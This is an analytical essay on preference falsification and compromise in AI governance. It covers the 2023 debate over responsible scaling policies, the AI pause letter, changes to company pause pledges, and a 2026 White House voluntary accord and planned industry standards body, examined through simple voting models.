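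An organiser can get around the problem by collecting conditional promises in private. Tegmark invited employees who feared a backlash to write to him and promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did. In the first row of the table, this would produce all ten signatures, because everyone's condition is met if all ten sign at once. The method works only if employees trust the organiser to keep their names secret until they sign together.

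Kuran's theory is hard to test, because a sudden shift in public positions can also mean that people have changed their minds. A serious accident could persuade people who had sincerely opposed a rule. To tell the difference, researchers need evidence of private views from before the shift, such as anonymous surveys. Secret ballots, like the one at Codex in 2012, reduce the pressure on members but hide how each member voted.

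### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

People who privately want a very strict standard may keep quiet because they fear that a radical demand will discredit a moderate one. But a radical demand could also make the moderate one look reasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, it increased support for the moderate group, which seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

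Evidence from real protests is consistent with this. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil activists blocked a motorway around London in 2022. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), they report that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. This is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment, because other events may have changed people's views in the same weeks. Extreme protests can also reduce support for the movements that use them, as Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020).

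An older experiment tested whether an extreme request makes people more likely to accept a smaller one, and whether the same person has to make both. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, asked students to accompany young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. About one in six agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, which everyone refused, about half then agreed to the trip. The advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. People seem to have agreed because the requester had made a concession, and a moderate group doesn't make a concession when some other group asks for more.

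These results give little support to the idea that calling for a halt to AI development makes a weaker rule easier to pass, because the call is a radical aim and usually comes from different people than those proposing the weaker rule. The results also don't clearly show that the call does harm. The experiments measured the opinions of people outside the dispute, but officials and company executives may judge a proposal by who else supports it.

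### The dispute over scaling policies

In 2023, people worried about AI argued over whether to support a compromise without also saying that they wanted something stricter. The compromise was a *responsible scaling policy*. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines this as a statement of what level of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections. The policy also sets out when the developer would have to stop scaling up or deploying its systems until the protections improved. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

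Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, had helped to promote scaling policies. When people asked whether he actually wanted a pause, he answered in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on more capable AI and on the hardware most useful for training it. But others thought that the risks were far off, that researchers would learn to manage them, or that staying ahead of other countries mattered more. People with any of these views could support a promise to pause under certain conditions, so Karnofsky called scaling policies a "robustly good compromise". He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

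Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe attacked this kind of support in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that many people who privately thought AI development should stop were much louder about their support for scaling policies than about that view. The two argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, even if every sentence is true.

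Leahy and Gabe's best argument is that each person who stays quiet makes it harder for the next to speak, which is the mechanism Kuran describes. They report that people often told them they were a minority voice, and that AI companies used the safety community's apparent moderation against them. The remedy they proposed was also a cascade, in which prominent organisations would first say that development should stop, then safety staff at the companies would repeat it, and finally the companies' leaders would feel able to agree.

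Suppose D and E in the five-actor example both say only that they support 40, and a legislator takes this as their ideal point. The median of the five stated positions is still 40, but the average falls from 48 to 32. This doesn't affect a legislator looking for the option that can win a majority, but it misleads one who weighs how strongly people feel or wants to know whether anyone would support 70.

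Supporters of scaling policies had a good reply to the charge of dishonesty. As a commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post pointed out, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, provided they don't conceal the preference for $20 elsewhere. The post's only evidence of how many people concealed a preference comes from Leahy and Gabe's private conversations. A follow-up by one of them, *on lies and liars*, describes the objection that "lies of omission are not lies" as disappointing. Whether omission counts as lying matters less than whether listeners formed a false belief, and the pair's own experience suggests that some did.

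Someone who wants an ideal pause may not want the kind of pause that governments might really adopt. Karnofsky thought that an American moratorium on the largest training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, but that a poorly enforced pause by executive order, which the next president might reverse, would be bad. Development could speed up sharply after a weak pause, or move to people who cared less about the risks. His preferences were therefore not single-peaked, because he liked a strong pause best but preferred scaling policies to some weaker pauses. It would have been equally misleading to say that he secretly wanted a halt or that he opposed one.

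Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop the idea of scaling policies, made the case for them on different grounds. Christiano (2023), *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, estimated that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, which would still leave a lot of it. He also thought they would make effective regulation more likely by showing which precautions were practical and giving outsiders something specific to criticise. He would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. A critical reply to his post argued that they would, because companies would lobby governments to adopt the companies' own framework, which would make AI seem safe without making it so.

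E's choice about a standard of 40 depended on the same kind of forecast. People on both sides could therefore want the same law and agree on their estimate of the danger but still disagree about scaling policies.

### Stating a preference and supporting a compromise

A third position, between these two, is to state one's preference openly and then support the compromise. Karnofsky and Christiano both did this in their posts. Karnofsky argued that supporters of scaling policies should be open about their preferences so that nobody mistook the policies for a better alternative to regulation. He added that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

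This position answers the charge of misleading people, but it has drawbacks. A long post has room for both halves of the message, but only one may come across in a headline or a meeting with a legislator. The first half may also frighten away moderates. If C learns that E regards 40 as a step towards 90, C may vote against 40 to avoid a worse fallback in the next round. Supporters who stay silent about their preference avoid that problem for a while, but they will look worse if it comes out later.

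Openness about private preferences seems better when the same people will negotiate repeatedly, because they need others to believe their later statements. It is harder to defend when a supporter has only one chance to win a vote. Even then, not volunteering a preference is different from denying it when asked.

### A letter that signatories did not want carried out

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a wider gap between signatures and preferences in *Pause For Thought* (2023). In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months, and thousands of people signed it. Later that year, the organisers of a debate about pausing AI couldn't find a participant to argue for the letter's proposal, although many of them had signed the letter.

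Participants objected that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway, so the pause might change nothing. They also argued that hardware would keep improving during the pause, and AI capabilities might jump suddenly afterward. The most careful developers would be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the others. Participants argued instead for a pause just before AI became dangerous, a pause until regulators were ready, a total stop, or no pause at all.

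Alexander concludes that the letter was such a diluted compromise that nobody really supported it, and that people signed to express support for one of the positions it fell between. E, by contrast, voted for 55 over 20 because E wanted the group to adopt 55. Some signatories seem to have supported a demand they would have thought useless or harmful if adopted, because they valued the attention it would bring. Such a coalition can be large when its demand is published but have no agreed position if someone accepts it.

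The evidence comes from one debate among people who knew the subject unusually well. Most of the signatories did not take part, and some may have wanted exactly what the letter asked for.

### What happened to the promises to pause

For a time, the agreement Karnofsky hoped for seemed to be forming. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. In 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks but does not require them to pause.

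Anthropic, whose 2023 policy had been the first, weakened it in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

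The change supports the critics' view that a company's promise to pause was a poor substitute for a law. METR and Christiano had said much the same in 2023, so the change does not show that they were wrong to support scaling policies as a first step. California's law is some evidence for Christiano's prediction that the policies would help regulation, but nobody can know whether lawmakers would have passed a stricter law if there had been no company frameworks to copy.

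The change also doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere when it made the pledge. A developer in a stag hunt will want to pause if its rivals do and to continue if they don't. As its lead shrinks, it loses more by pausing alone and achieves less. An observer in 2023 could have asked how much Anthropic would lose by keeping the pledge in a close race, and whether anyone outside the company could stop it from changing the policy. Christiano noted at the time that Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, and he wanted independent oversight.

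### The White House accord

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies asked for more than the US government was willing to give. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Hassabis had proposed a US-backed standards body in July, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called on the government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination and argued each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

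The quick agreement with Amodei looks like one of Kuran's cascades. Leahy and Gabe had claimed in 2023 that many company leaders privately wanted development to stop but would not say so, because it would hurt their ability to compete. However, Musk's endorsement was three words long, and leaders can agree that everyone should slow down without committing to go first. Anthropic did make one unilateral promise, to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. This is closer to the costly early step in the calculation above, and it would be stronger evidence once the evaluators had published something unwelcome to the company.

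On 29 September, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk signed a voluntary accord at the White House with President Trump, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord's four steps for companies included adopting internal controls, hiring an independent auditor to check them and setting up a board committee to review the results. The text said it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Amodei said how to address the technology's risks was still under discussion.

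*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord as a sign that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation. The companies may have had something else to gain from a friendly meeting. Trump used the occasion to support rapid construction of data centres despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

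The accord acquired deadlines on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the companies. Reuters lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
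| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but each company chooses its own auditor, and the statement includes no penalty for a bad report or a missed deadline.

### A standards authority run by the industry

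Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a permanent organisation. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

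The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the new body would set standards for testing AI models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined. Without such powers, it would depend on its members' willingness to stay and comply.

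The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary by 李 (Li Jia) of The Information's story, the White House had drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

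By late September, the founders had not decided who could join, how to define a frontier model or whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubted it had enough resources. Possible scientific advisers included Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list.

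By early December, no launch had become public, so the authority was still a plan. The founders' target date was a few weeks or months away.

### Three explanations for the developers' support

The companies that signed the accord may have accepted it as the best rule available, used it to avoid a law or hoped to gain an advantage over rivals. Their signatures don't show which of these motives they had. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a regulator and Hassabis's company had asked for one, yet all three companies signed the same text.

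The **sincere second choice** explanation fits Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well. They had asked for federal oversight, the draft order had stalled, and by 29 September the realistic alternatives were a voluntary accord or none. They resemble E in the five-actor example, voting for 55 when 90 was not on the ballot. The main reason for doubt is that a company risks little by asking for a law the government does not intend to pass. Legislation became more likely after the Democrats' victories in the November elections, so a company's lobbying in 2027 will be better evidence of what it wants than its statements in September 2026.

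**Avoiding a law.** A voluntary standard can reduce the pressure for a binding one. Suppose the present rule is 20, a law of 70 will pass with probability p, and a voluntary accord would immediately raise the standard to 30. The accord would also change the chance of the law to p′. The expected standard is 20 + 50p without the accord and 30 + 40p′ with it. A wants the lower of the two and E wants the higher. They are equal when:

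p′ = 1.25p − 0.25

| Chance of a law without the accord | The accord raises the expected standard if the chance with it stays above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% |

If the chance of a law is 50%, A should sign only if the accord will cut it to below 37.5%, and E should sign only if it won't. One of them gains whatever the other loses from a change in the expected standard. If both sign because of the accord's effect on the expected standard, they must disagree about how it will change the chance of a law, and one of them is wrong. E's condition is harder to meet if companies don't fully comply. If the accord raises the standard only to 25 in practice, the chance of a law has to stay above 44% for E to gain.

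This explanation fits Meta and Nvidia better than the other companies, since their leaders had opposed a regulator before they accepted voluntary steps. But the accord mentions turning its steps into law, which would be odd if it were meant only to prevent one. The accord might also make a law easier to write, as Christiano expected scaling policies to do. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September had demanded binding rules, which showed that they were not willing to rely on voluntary steps.

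The accord itself gives the three developers little advantage over their rivals Meta and xAI, which accepted the same terms. If Congress later made the steps compulsory for every developer, auditors and board committees would burden small companies more than large ones. The standards authority offers a clearer way to gain an advantage, because its founders would help decide which models need testing. Li reports concern that the authority could become a barrier for competitors, especially developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

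The same report weakens the case that the founders aim to burden these rivals now. According to the report, the authority was not expected to assess Meta or many open-model developers in its first round, although its standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. At first, the founders would bear costs that these competitors avoid, whereas a bootlegger would more likely have insisted on the opposite arrangement. But control over the threshold could become useful later, so the authority's membership rules will be better evidence of the founders' motives than its first list of models. If the authority gave open-model developers a vote on the threshold and the founders supported that, protection from rivals would be a less likely motive.

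A company can have more than one of these motives, and its executives may disagree among themselves. Meeting the December and January deadlines will not show which motives a company has, because one that wants to avoid a law has as much reason to meet them as one that wants a stricter rule. A reluctant company would have more to lose than a keen one by publishing an unfavourable audit, delaying a profitable model because of such an audit, or supporting a bill that would make audits compulsory.
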